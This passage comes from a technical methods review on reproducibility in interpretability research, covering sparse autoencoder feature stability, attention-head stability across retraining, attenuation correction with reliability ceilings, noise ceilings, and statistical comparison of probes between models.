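The overlap depends on how researchers train and score the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more with longer training or with autoencoders that use an older sparsity penalty. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores of increasing strictness: the average cosine similarity of the best matches, the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and the share that meets a two-sided standard like Paulo and Belrose's. McCann's figure of 98% matching features is based on decoder directions alone and a threshold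 of 0.5, so it isn't comparable with the 30% for Llama.

A feature without a counterpart in another dictionary may still belong to structure that recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of a fixed GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction and the network's word predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four unstable features were removed for every stable one.

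As a group, the unstable features occupied a similar region of activation space in every dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features, and these directions described the unstable features of other dictionaries almost as well as those dictionaries' own main directions did. The region's effective dimension is 59% to 65% of the full space, so even a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the variance of evenly spread directions. The evidence for shared structure is therefore the small loss of accuracy when one dictionary's directions are used to describe another's features, not the overlap alone.

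Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions and reappeared in nearly every dictionary. The other 20 lay in one plane, where many sets of directions can describe the same data, and reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Such a plane is therefore enough to produce instability, but they caution that other causes may contribute in real networks. In a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, so stability in the trained network isn't just a product of the method.

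Disagreement between dictionaries also limits comparisons between networks. If two dictionaries trained on the same network share 30% of their features, a 25% overlap between dictionaries from two aligned networks could mean that the networks are nearly as similar as the method can detect. A study of retrained networks therefore needs several dictionaries per network, just as the nested design uses several probes per network.

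*PhysSAE* (2026) used this design on small networks trained to solve physics equations, with three dictionaries per network. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 across dictionaries, but retraining the networks barely changed a measure of how localised causal effects were. A summary result can therefore be reproducible even if the features used to compute it are not.

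### Attention heads in retrained networks

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained whole networks. They studied 26 designs, with 50 runs per design for models of 2, 4 and 8 layers and 5 runs per design for 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it reads from. These weights refer to positions in the text, so researchers can compare them between runs without aligning activations.

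For each head, Bali and colleagues found the most similar head in the same layer of another run, using the cosine between their attention weights averaged over 100 prompts. In an 8-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but left the same dip in the middle layers. Reordered heads or rotated activations therefore can't explain the dip.

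Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can have a cosine similarity well above zero, and taking the best match raises the score further. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a head's behaviour is reproducible. The difference between layers is more informative than the score itself. Stability also fell sharply with longer prompts, so scores are comparable only if the prompts are of similar length.

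The residual stream, the running sum to which attention heads and other components add their results, was more similar between runs than the heads were, and Bali and colleagues conclude that it is more stable. However, they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosines of attention weights. These measures have different chance levels, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, similar residual streams can occur with different heads, because several heads can divide the same computation differently in each run.

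Head stability also depended on the optimiser. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and hardly affected how well the models predicted text. Two training methods with nearly equal performance can therefore have different reliability ceilings for their heads, so a ceiling measured on Adam runs shouldn't be used for a model trained with AdamW.

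## When dividing by a reliability ceiling misleads

Attenuation correction divides an observed correlation by its reliability ceiling, so an error in the ceiling changes the result. If the probe outputs of two models correlate at 0.30 and the true ceiling is 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.60. Estimating the ceiling as 0.40 raises the result to 0.75, and estimating it as 0.25 raises it to 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation. Even an accurate ceiling can mislead, because repeated probe runs may consistently measure something other than the intended property.

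### Estimated reliabilities near zero

Li and Ni applied the correction to their two scores for the difficulty of training images, one based on early prediction error and the other on fluctuations in the correct class's probability. They analysed each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 separately, with about 500 images per class and two training runs. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in magnitude.

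The reliability estimate for an average of runs is 1 − MSW/MSB, which is negative whenever the mean square within items exceeds the mean square between items. In these classes it fell as low as −0.06. The correction divides by the square root of the product of two reliabilities, so Li and Ni replaced any product below one billionth with one billionth, which produced corrected correlations as large as about 24,000.

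Such extreme cases were rare, since both estimated reliabilities were above about 0.06 in at least 67 of the 70 classes. A corrected correlation exceeds 1 whenever the observed correlation is larger than the estimated ceiling, which happens easily when the true correlation is high. Both scores also came from the same two runs, so shared noise probably raised the observed correlations. The figure of 70 therefore measures how often the standard correction failed on these data, not how often reliability was close to zero.

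An estimated correlation can exceed 1 after correction for reliability, even though the true correlation can't. Tan and Deng mistakenly describe their corrected correlation of 0.46 between a vision model and brain recordings as bounded by 1, though the mistake hardly matters with their reliability of 0.73.

Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the correction stays infinite even when the observed correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs. Their result counts only the cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive.

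1. The squared corrected correlation is $r_{\text{obs}}^2 / (\hat{\rho}_X \hat{\rho}_Y)$. Since $\hat{\rho}_Y$ is below 1, this is at least $r_{\text{obs}}^2 / \hat{\rho}_X$.
2. Sampling error can put $\hat{\rho}_X$ anywhere just above zero. Suppose its probability of landing in a short interval there is at least $c$ times the interval's length.
3. The average of $1/\hat{\rho}_X$ over estimates between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ then contributes at least

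$$\int_{\varepsilon}^{\delta} \frac{c}{t}\, dt = c \ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

Estimates between 0.001 and 0.01 are about a tenth as likely as estimates between 0.01 and 0.1, but their reciprocals are about ten times larger. Each further tenfold step towards zero therefore adds about the same amount to the average reciprocal, which makes the average infinite. Using separate runs makes the numerator independent of the errors in the denominator, but the denominator can still be close to zero.

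A typical corrected value can be close to the true value even when the mean squared error is infinite. The probability that the estimated ceiling is near zero falls exponentially with the number of items, so the problem matters in practice when items are few and reliability is low.

### Correcting only when reliability is clearly above zero

Li and Ni propose a rule that leaves the correlation uncorrected when either reliability could plausibly be zero.

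1. For each of the two measures, compute MSB, MSW and the reliability estimate $\hat{\rho}$ from $K$ runs.
2. Test whether the reliability differs from zero. If runs agreed only by chance, MSB/MSW would usually be close to 1. The ratio must exceed $q_{\text{gate}}$, the value it would exceed only 10% of the time by chance.
3. If either measure fails this test, report the observed correlation and label it as uncorrected.
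4. If both pass, compute an upper confidence bound for each reliability, $u = 1 - (1 - \hat{\rho})/q_{\text{ucb}}$, where $q_{\text{ucb}}$ is the value that MSW/MSB would exceed 10% of the time by chance.
5. If the observed correlation uses a different number of runs, convert each bound with the Spearman–Brown formula.
6. Divide the observed correlation by $\sqrt{u_X u_Y}$, and cut the result off at 1 or −1.

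With 50 items and three runs, $q_{\text{gate}}$ is 1.357 and $q_{\text{ucb}}$ is 1.392, so an estimated reliability must exceed about 0.26 to pass. Suppose the estimated reliabilities are 0.40 and 0.50 and the observed correlation is 0.30. The standard correction gives 0.30/√0.20 = 0.67. The rule uses the upper bounds, 0.57 and 0.64, and gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. Using upper bounds makes the correction smaller, so the rule usually errs towards correcting too little.

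The simulations used a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for each three-run average, except where noted in the table. The error columns show mean squared error.

| Setting | No correction | Standard correction, cut off at ±1 | Gated rule | Cases left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items (base case) | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 items | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 items | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |
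| 50 items, true correlation 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 50 items, reliabilities 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 42% |

With 500 items, the rule reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048, which still means a typical error of about 0.22 for a true correlation of 0.4. In the base case, the rule mainly prevents harm, since it leaves the correlation uncorrected in 87% of cases and has the same error as making no correction.

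An uncorrected correlation is a poor estimate of the true one. In the base case it averages about 0.08, a fifth of the true value. Even when both measures pass the test, the rule multiplies the correlation by at most 2.12, while a full correction would multiply it by 5. Researchers should therefore treat an uncorrected result as too noisy to correct, not as evidence that two models disagree.

The test matters most when there is little data. With 20 items and a reliability of 0.1, removing the test raised the error from 0.185 to 0.471, but with 500 items and a reliability of 0.2, removing it lowered the error slightly. Li and Ni don't claim that their rule is optimal. When the true correlation was 0.8, another method did better, with an error of 0.29. That method simulates data from the estimated reliabilities to choose a minimum value for the denominator.

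A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more directly. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) describes an R package that computes confidence sets for corrected correlations. Such intervals can cover almost the full range from −1 to 1. In simulations by Li and Ni, one type of interval had an average width of about 1.9 when the reliabilities were 0.2.

### From difficulty scores to probe outputs

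The real data in this work are difficulty scores for images, not probe scores. The proof of infinite error still applies to probe scores because it doesn't assume a particular distribution. It does require that the reliability estimates can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and that the observed correlation is independent of them once the recipe-wide values are fixed. Item-by-item probe outputs from separate training runs can meet both conditions.

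The test and the confidence bounds make the stronger assumptions that values and noise are normally distributed, that noise is equal for every item, and that items are independent. Probe data can violate each of these assumptions.

A probe output between 0 and 1 usually varies less between runs when it is near either end. Li and Ni check for unequal noise by correlating each item's variance across runs with its mean. When the correlation was around 0.74, their 90% bounds covered the true reliability in only 79% to 84% of simulations. They recommend using the larger of the standard bound and a bootstrap bound when this correlation is above 0.5 in magnitude. But the check could show a correlation near zero for probe outputs, because their noise may be largest in the middle of the range. Analysing the sum $w^{\top}h + b$ before the probe converts it to a value between 0 and 1 would probably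 make the noise more even.

Items are not independent when the data are cosines or distances. Vicidomini's 528 cosines per model came from only 33 truth directions, so an error in one direction affects 32 cosines. An F-test that treats the cosines as independent would understate the uncertainty. Resampling the relations or the statements would be safer, and rewordings of one statement should be resampled together.

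None of this applies to a single accuracy, AUC or R², because attenuation correction is only for correlations between item-level results.

### Noise that two measurements share

Two measurements from the same training run can agree because both contain that run's peculiarities. If $c$ is the correlation between their errors, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{obs}} = r^*\sqrt{\rho_X \rho_Y} + c\sqrt{(1 - \rho_X)(1 - \rho_Y)}$$

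Dividing by the ceiling recovers $r^*$ from the first term but also enlarges the second term. With reliabilities of 0.67 and an error correlation of 0.3, the corrected value is too high by 0.15. Li and Ni found the same inflation in a simulation with these values, and an inflation of 0.29 when the errors correlated at 0.6. Doubling the number of runs in each average halves the inflation. With reliabilities of 0.90 and an error correlation of 0.3, the inflation is only 0.03.

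Li and Ni used four runs to keep the error correlation of 0.28 between their difficulty scores from affecting the result. They took the early-error score from one run, the fluctuation score from another, and the reliabilities from the remaining two. With these separate runs, the gated rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. When they took both scores from the same runs, the rule gave 0.94.

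The formula predicts an inflation of about 0.05 for these scores, close to the difference of 0.06. But the real data alone don't prove that shared errors caused the difference, because the standard correction ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the 12 ways to assign four runs to the roles in this design. The case for separate runs therefore rests on the formula and the simulations.

The same problem arises in probing when a researcher asks whether the statements that are hard for a truth probe are also the ones the model answers incorrectly. If the claim is about a training recipe, the probe outputs should come from one run and the answers from another. If the claim is about a single network, the peculiarities shared by its probe outputs and answers are part of the relation under study, so there is no retraining noise to correct for.

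With several runs, researchers can check for shared errors directly. For each measurement, they subtract each item's average over all runs, then correlate the two measurements' remainders from the same run. If the correlation is clearly above zero, researchers should take the two measurements from different runs.

Noise shared across replicates of a measurement has the opposite effect. Maier and colleagues show that noise correlated between trials raises every noise-ceiling estimate they studied, because the estimators count it as signal. In probing, this could happen if researchers fit the probes for all runs on the same 1,600 labelled statements. That sample's peculiarities would recur in every run and make the probe outputs look more reliable than they are. The ceiling would then be too high for claims about probes trained on other statements. Drawing a new training sample for each run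 avoids this.

Dividing by a reliability can't remove every kind of bias. Li and Ni simulated objects that tend to keep moving in the same direction, and added random errors to the observed positions. If one observed position is too high by chance, the movement into it looks too large and the movement out of it too small. Consecutive movements therefore appear to reverse each other, even when the objects move steadily. Estimates from a single set of observations missed the true persistence by 0.44 on average. When Li and Ni instead correlated each movement in one set with the next movement in a second, independent set, and then corrected for reliability, the average error fell to 0.0007. Researchers who track a probe score from checkpoint to checkpoint could face the same problem, because an error in one score affects the changes on both sides of it.

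### Reliable measurements of the wrong property

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it measures the intended property. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but wrong, and repeated weighing can't reveal the error.

Suppose a truth probe's outputs in recipe A have a variance of 1, of which truth contributes 0.1, sentence length 0.8 and training noise 0.1. In recipe B, length contributes 0.9, noise contributes 0.1 and truth contributes nothing. Both sets of outputs have a reliability of 0.90. They correlate at 0.85, and dividing by the ceiling of 0.90 gives 0.94. This correlation comes entirely from sentence length, but a reader could take it to mean that the two recipes represent truth almost identically.

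The comparison changes if the researcher removes the effect of sentence length from both sets. A's remaining outputs have a reliability of 0.5, because truth and noise contribute equally. B's have a reliability of zero, so the test for non-zero reliability should usually fail, and the researcher would then leave the correlation uncorrected. Removing the effect of length works well only if length and truth are unrelated across the test statements. If true statements tend to be longer, it also removes some of the information about truth. A better test set has equal numbers of long and short statements among both the true and the false ones.

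Real datasets contain such cues. One is the wording of the number comparisons that Garg's text baseline classified almost perfectly. Retrained networks could reproduce the same wording-based answers just as consistently, and this problem would show up in the floor but not in the reliability ceiling.

Brain recordings have a similar weakness. Maier and colleagues point out that a film scene may change viewers' heart rate or gaze at the same moment on every viewing. These changes affect the recordings but aren't neural activity. Because they repeat, they count as signal and raise the noise ceiling, and a model can score higher by predicting them.

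A network's architecture can also produce reproducible results without any learning. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used image networks to predict activity in the human visual cortex. On a set of synthetic images, a vision transformer with random weights did well on their measure of how closely a network matches the brain. They suggest that the images interact with biases built into the architecture. A comparison between probes should therefore include untrained copies of each network, even when the trained runs agree closely.

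Even a floor, untrained copies and a balanced test set together can't rule out a cue that the researcher hasn't thought of.

### Too few runs, or runs of different kinds

Two training runs may not be enough to estimate reliability, even with many items. For 1,000 items and a true reliability of 0.5, Li and Ni put the standard deviation of the single-run estimate at 0.024 with two runs and 0.012 with twenty, but these figures assume that a run's noise is independent across items.

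Their own data suggest that it often isn't. For the early-error score on CIFAR-10, they estimated reliability from 300 random draws of four out of eight runs. The middle 95% of these estimates ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, even though each used 50,000 images. With independent noise, the range would have been only about 0.01 wide. Some runs must have changed the scores of many images together, and adding more images can't average out these changes. The choice of runs is therefore a separate source of uncertainty, so researchers should recompute the reliability with different subsets of runs.

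A recipe may also produce several kinds of network. Li and Ni cite work from 2020 in which one recipe yielded models that generalised differently. If 20% of a recipe's runs belong to a second kind, three runs have a 52% chance of all being the same kind, and ten runs have an 11% chance. If the sample misses the second kind, the estimated reliability will be too high. A later run of that kind may then look like evidence that recipes differ.

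*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight language models that differed only in their starting weights and data order, and only five converged to a similar quality. Collapsed models can look more interpretable than good ones on the study's measure of how well a unit's parameters identify the inputs that drive it. Choosing runs by how clear their probe results looked could therefore have favoured the collapsed models, so the study separated the runs by quality alone, before computing any interpretability score. A random sample of three of the eight runs would include at least one of the three that did not reach similar quality 82% of the time.

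Some conditions shouldn't be averaged, because they measure different things. On a set of school science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt had no solved examples. With two solved examples, Qwen2-1.5B won by 16.6 points. Averaging the two conditions gave Qwen2-1.5B a lead of 6.4 points and hid the reversal. Across four benchmarks, averaging produced a single winner in 15 of 16 such cases. Averaging probe results over different prompt formats could also hide a reversal.

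Runs can also show the same pattern of results at different strengths. *Coefficient alpha*, a common reliability estimate in psychology, assumes that all replicates show the pattern equally strongly. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* cites a simulation in which violating this assumption produced an estimate of around 0.55 when the true reliability was 0.70. If a run-independent predictor correlates with the measurements at 0.50, using the lower estimate raises the corrected correlation from 0.60 to 0.67. The paper recommends conservative corrections because reliability estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data.

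A good model's score can also exceed the estimated noise ceiling, because estimators underestimate the ceiling for averages when the signal differs between replicates. Maier and colleagues show that the size of this error can't be determined from the estimates alone. Simulations with different true ceilings produced nearly the same estimates as the real recordings, and the true ceiling for an average could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1. A normalised score above 1 may therefore result from a ceiling estimate that is too low rather than from the model predicting noise.

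### Small models in place of a large one

When a large model has been trained only once, researchers can't measure its reliability under retraining. They might instead retrain small models and apply the reliability measured on those to the large one.

A reliability ceiling measured on small models may not suit a large one. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much word predictions differed between training runs. The predictions first became more similar and then diverged. Later in training, they became similar again faster in larger models than in smaller ones, and in the smallest they never did. If probe results follow the same pattern, a ceiling from small models would be too low for a large model, and the corrected agreement would be too high.

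Other results suggest the opposite. Jordan found more real variation between fine-tuning runs of BERT-Large than of BERT-Base, and both outliers among the 50 PolyPythias runs were at the largest model size. These studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other, but they don't provide a safe rule for extrapolating from small models to large ones.

The choice of test items also complicates the comparison. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than for rare tokens and content words. A reliability estimate from sentences full of common words may therefore be too high for a probe that tests knowledge of rare names.

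A researcher with only one run of each large model can still show how the conclusion depends on the unknown reliability. Suppose the item-level results of two large models correlate at 0.70.

| Assumed reliability of both models | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 |

If the two models were equally reliable, a reliability below 0.70 would imply a true correlation above 1. Reliabilities that low are therefore implausible unless the observed correlation of 0.70 is high by chance or the models share noise. Reliabilities of 0.70 or higher are consistent with recipes that differ substantially or hardly at all.

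### Gaps behind a score close to the ceiling

An encoding analysis predicts many activations at once and usually averages the result into one score, so a high score can hide a complete failure on part of the activity. Suppose a network's activations vary along two perfectly reproducible directions: sentence topic, with a variance of 19, and truth, with a variance of 1. A model that predicts topic perfectly and ignores truth explains 95% of the variance, and therefore reaches 95% of the ceiling. A model that predicts 95% of the variance in each direction gets the same score. Such imbalances are realistic, because the hard property in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues explained only about 5% of the variance.

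Nakamura and colleagues developed recovery profiles to find such gaps in predictions of brain activity. Eight people had viewed the same 515 photographs repeatedly in a brain scanner. The method works as follows for each person and brain region.

1. Split the repeated recordings of each photograph into two random groups and average each group.
2. Predict one average from the other with a regression limited to a small number of dimensions, and record which response patterns the regression can produce.
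3. Repeat this for 20 random splits and in both directions. The patterns that recur most consistently become the reference directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, each with a weight for how consistently it recurred.
4. Predict the same brain region from a network's activations, and compute how much of each reference direction lies within the space of predicted patterns:

$$c_j = \lVert Q^{\top} u_j \rVert^2$$

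The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space. The coverage $c_j$ is 1 if the direction lies entirely inside the space and 0 if it is perpendicular to the space. For example, if the predictions vary only along (1, 0), a reference direction of (0.6, 0.8) has a coverage of 0.36. The recovery profile gives the weighted average coverage of the first direction, the first two, and so on up to the first ten.

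The first three reference directions carried 89% of the total weight on average. They were not simply the directions with the largest variance, since the same number of largest-variance directions covered only 43% of the reference, while predictions from another person's brain covered 85%.

The key comparison used 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks, each pair sharing an architecture and differing in prediction accuracy by at most 0.01. Their accuracies differed by only 0.002 on average, but the trained networks' average coverage was higher by 0.149. When two other people's brains predicted a person's activity about equally well, their average coverages differed by less than 0.035 in 90% of cases. The difference exceeded 0.035 in 23 of the 29 network pairs, and the trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23. Networks with nearly equal prediction accuracy therefore often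 differed in coverage by more than was usual in the human comparisons.

A direction can lie within the space of predicted patterns even if the network predicts a person's response along it poorly, so coverage doesn't measure prediction accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues found that directions with higher coverage also tended to be easier to predict, but they recommend reporting both measures. They tested the method only on early and intermediate visual areas, with linear predictions, and they don't interpret the individual directions.

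The method requires repeated measurements and a target with several dimensions, so it doesn't suit a truth probe with one label per statement. It could suit an encoding analysis of activations, with retrained and aligned networks replacing repeated recordings. A simpler option is to report each reproducible direction's explained variance and reliability. Directions with little variance will often have low reliability, so the same test for a reliability above zero is needed before their scores are divided by a ceiling.

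## Comparing two models step by step

Many choices in a probing study affect the score, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the results can unintentionally favour one model. The procedure below therefore compares the scores last.

1. State whether the claim concerns two networks or two training recipes.
2. Fix the test items, labels, prompt format and token position.
3. Choose each model's layer on data that play no part in the final score.
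4. Use the same class of probe, tuning procedure and training examples for both models.
5. Compute the floor and input ceiling for the texts and the scores of each model's untrained copies.
6. Estimate how much the scores vary between test items and, for claims about recipes, between training runs.
7. Report both scores and their difference, with an interval for the difference.

### Two networks or two recipes

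Only a claim about two recipes needs repeated training runs. For two networks, the main source of chance is the sample of test items, so both probes should face the same ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, compare two probes' accuracies with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which one probe is right and the other wrong:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

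Here $n_A$ is the number of items that only A's probe gets right, and $n_B$ the number that only B's probe gets right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that, out of 400 statements, A's probe alone is right on 46 and B's alone is right on 28. A's accuracy is then 4.5 percentage points higher, and χ² is 18²/74 = 4.4, which is significant. If the two probes had been tested on separate sets of 400 statements and scored about 0.84 and 0.80, the same difference would have had a p-value of about 0.10.

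A significant result may still be hard to repeat. Zhu and colleagues estimate a comparison's power by drawing many samples from the test data and calculating the share in which the difference is significant. They aim for at least 80%. If the true rates match those in the example, a repeat with 400 new statements would find a significant difference only about 55% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 720 statements.

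McNemar's test doesn't apply to AUC or R². For these measures, the researcher can bootstrap the test items, using the same draws for both models.

### Items, prompts and token position

Both models should receive the same text, but they may split it into different tokens, and chat models add their own markers around it. So the twelfth token can be the end of a statement in one model and the middle of a word in the other. Positions are easier to match if they are defined by role, such as the full stop that ends the statement. If one model accepts only shorter texts, the researcher should shorten them for both. If the models receive different texts, each needs its own floor and input ceiling.

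Training and test sets must also not share identical or nearly identical activations. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found suspiciously high probe scores in a control experiment and traced them to short or formulaic answers, which produced such activations. A random split had put copies in both sets. Keeping each group of copies on one side of the split removed the leak. Such leaks can also bias a comparison between models, because one model may produce more near-copies than the other.

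### Choosing a layer

Layer 8 of a 12-layer network has no natural counterpart in a 40-layer network, and matching layers by relative depth can still favour one model. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for whether a model's answer was correct did best at the final layer in the GPT-2 family, but 46% to 75% of the way through larger models. Comparing them at the final layer would have favoured GPT-2, and comparing them at 60% of the depth would have favoured the larger models.

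The usual solution is to compare each model's best layer. Researchers choose that layer without using the test items, so that a deeper model gains no advantage from having more layers to try. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did this for 32 language models. They trained grammar probes on every layer and picked the best layer by its score on the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated sentences. They then applied the chosen probe to sentences from a separate grammar benchmark. A researcher with only one dataset can split it into three parts for training the probes, choosing the layer and computing the final score.

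### Probes for representations of different widths

Zhu and colleagues advise changing only the network or only the probe between two configurations, because a difference in results would otherwise have two possible causes. This advice is hard to follow when the models have different widths, because a wider representation also needs a larger probe. With 1,600 training statements, a linear probe on 4,096 activations can normally fit any labels without error, including random ones.

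Each model needs its own probe, even though the probes then differ in size, because a probe fitted to one model performs worse when reused on the other. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe trained on GPT-2 had an AUC of 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium's activations, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. The GPT-2-Medium probe performed at chance on GPT-2.

Probe scores also depend on the penalty on large weights, the optimiser, the stopping rule and the data split, as *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Using the same penalty for both models can be unfair. If A's activations are ten times larger than B's, A's probe can use weights a tenth the size, so the penalty hardly affects it. It is fairer to rescale every activation to the same variance, then search the same range of penalties for each model on the held-out data used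 to choose the layer.

Zhu and colleagues used a bound on the gap between a fitted probe's accuracy and the best attainable accuracy to calculate how many training examples a probe needs. For a width of 4,096 and a margin of 0.05, they got about 40,000 examples, but that figure rests on a counting error. They assume that each of the probe's 4,097 weights, including the constant, can take $2^{32}$ values, and put the number of possible probes at $2^{32} \times 4{,}097$. Every combination of weights is a different probe, so the correct number is $2^{32 \times 4{,}097}$. With that number, the bound requires about 73 million examples, which is too many for it to guide any real study.

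A learning curve is more practical. The researcher trains both models' probes on 400, 800, 1,600 and more statements and compares the scores at each size. If A leads by 0.06 with 1,600 statements but by only 0.01 with 6,400, B's probe had too little training data at the smaller size. A lead that stays constant as the training set grows is better evidence that the representations differ.

Another option is to reduce both representations to the same number of dimensions, for example by keeping the 256 directions with the largest variance. This makes the probes equal in size but can discard a property that accounts for little variance. Two of the syntax probes used by Agarwal and colleagues instead learn from the labels how to map every representation to 256 dimensions. This keeps low-variance information available, but the mapping is larger for wider models, with about 197,000 weights at a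 width of 768 and over a million at 4,096. Neither method is neutral, so a conclusion that holds under both is safer.

### Test items still matter when there are many runs

For a claim about recipes, the researcher repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, on every training run.

An experiment by Sellam and colleagues shows that an interval based only on differences between runs can be far too narrow. They trained small classifiers on frozen BERT networks to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Their bias score was the correlation between a classifier's gender bias for 60 occupations and the real gender balance in those occupations. To reduce this score, they trained BERT networks on sentences in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns. Continuing to train 25 existing networks on these sentences gave an average score of 0.256, and training 25 new networks on them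 from the start gave 0.192.

| Source of chance in the analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

With 25 runs per method, the difference looked convincing until the analysis allowed for the small number of occupations.

The same experiment shows how much pairing helps. The original 25 networks had bias scores from 0.1 to 0.7, but when Sellam and colleagues compared each network with its own version after the extra training, the average drop of 0.162 had a p-value of 0.001. Networks trained separately under different recipes can't be paired this way, so detecting a difference between the recipes takes more runs or a larger effect.

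### A worked example with five runs per model

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains five networks with each of two recipes and probes all ten for the same numerical property on the same texts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| R² of each run | 0.57, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.022 | 0.056 |
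| Floor and input ceiling | 0.40 and 0.90 | 0.40 and 0.90 |
| Reliability of one run's item-by-item outputs | 0.90 | 0.60 |

**The difference.** A scores 0.06 higher than B. B's scores vary more, so Welch's method is safer because it doesn't assume equal variances. Real recipes can differ in variance by this much or more. Garg found that the smallest meta-analysis network's probe scores averaged 0.28 with a spread of 0.20, and left that network out of the main comparisons because it did not learn the task reliably.

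The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.022^2}{5} + \frac{0.056^2}{5}} \approx 0.027$$

Welch's formula gives about 5.2 degrees of freedom, so the 95% multiplier is 2.54. The interval is 0.06 ± 0.07, or about −0.01 to 0.13. The data favour A but are also compatible with no difference or a lead more than twice the observed one. The interval treats the test items as fixed, so it would be wider for a claim about new texts.

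Extra runs of B would reduce the uncertainty more than extra runs of A, because most of it comes from B. Adding seven runs of B alone would lower the standard error to about 0.019. Increasing both models to ten runs would give the same precision but require training ten new networks instead of seven.

A recovers (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.40 of the headroom, the range between the floor and the input ceiling, and B recovers 0.28. A stays ahead because the models share both reference points. The result is no more certain than before, since the same rescaling turns the interval for the difference into −0.02 to 0.26, which still includes zero.

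The statement that A recovers 43% more of the headroom than B depends heavily on the floor, but not on the ceiling, which cancels out of the ratio. A's share would be two and a half times B's with a floor of 0.50, but only 11% larger with a floor of zero. The difference between the raw scores would be 0.06 in every case.

The **reliability ceiling** is the highest average correlation possible between the item-by-item outputs of one run of A and one run of B. With reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, it is √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.73. If the observed correlation is 0.55, the estimated correlation without run-specific noise is 0.55/0.73 = 0.75, provided that both reliabilities are clearly above zero. The corrected correlation shows how similarly the two recipes rank the texts, not which one represents the property better.

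Dividing the R² scores by the reliabilities gives 0.60/0.90 = 0.67 for A and 0.54/0.60 = 0.90 for B. B now appears far better, but only because its results are harder to reproduce. Dividing by the square roots of the reliabilities gives 0.63 for A and 0.70 for B, so B still appears better. If B's reliability were 0.50, dividing by it would give an impossible R² of 1.08.

The averages of 0.60 and 0.54 need no such correction. Each run's R² already reflects its errors, and the average over runs estimates how well a typical network trained with the recipe will do. The interval should account for the variation between runs.

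### One released run of each model

If the developers of A and B had each trained and released only one of their five networks, there would be 25 possible pairs. A would lead in 21, B would lead in three, and one would tie. The difference would range from a lead of 0.03 for B to a lead of 0.17 for A. Even with large test sets, researchers who had only one pair could not tell that another pair might have given a different result.

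Even with only the two released networks, an interval over test items can support the claim that one network's activations predict the property better for this kind of text and this type of probe. It can't show that network A's architecture or training data caused the difference.

The researcher can also show how much variation between runs would explain the gap. If both recipes had the same average and a standard deviation of 0.02, two single runs would differ by less than about 0.055 in 95% of cases, so a gap of 0.06 would be slightly unusual. With a standard deviation of 0.05, gaps of up to 0.14 would be normal.

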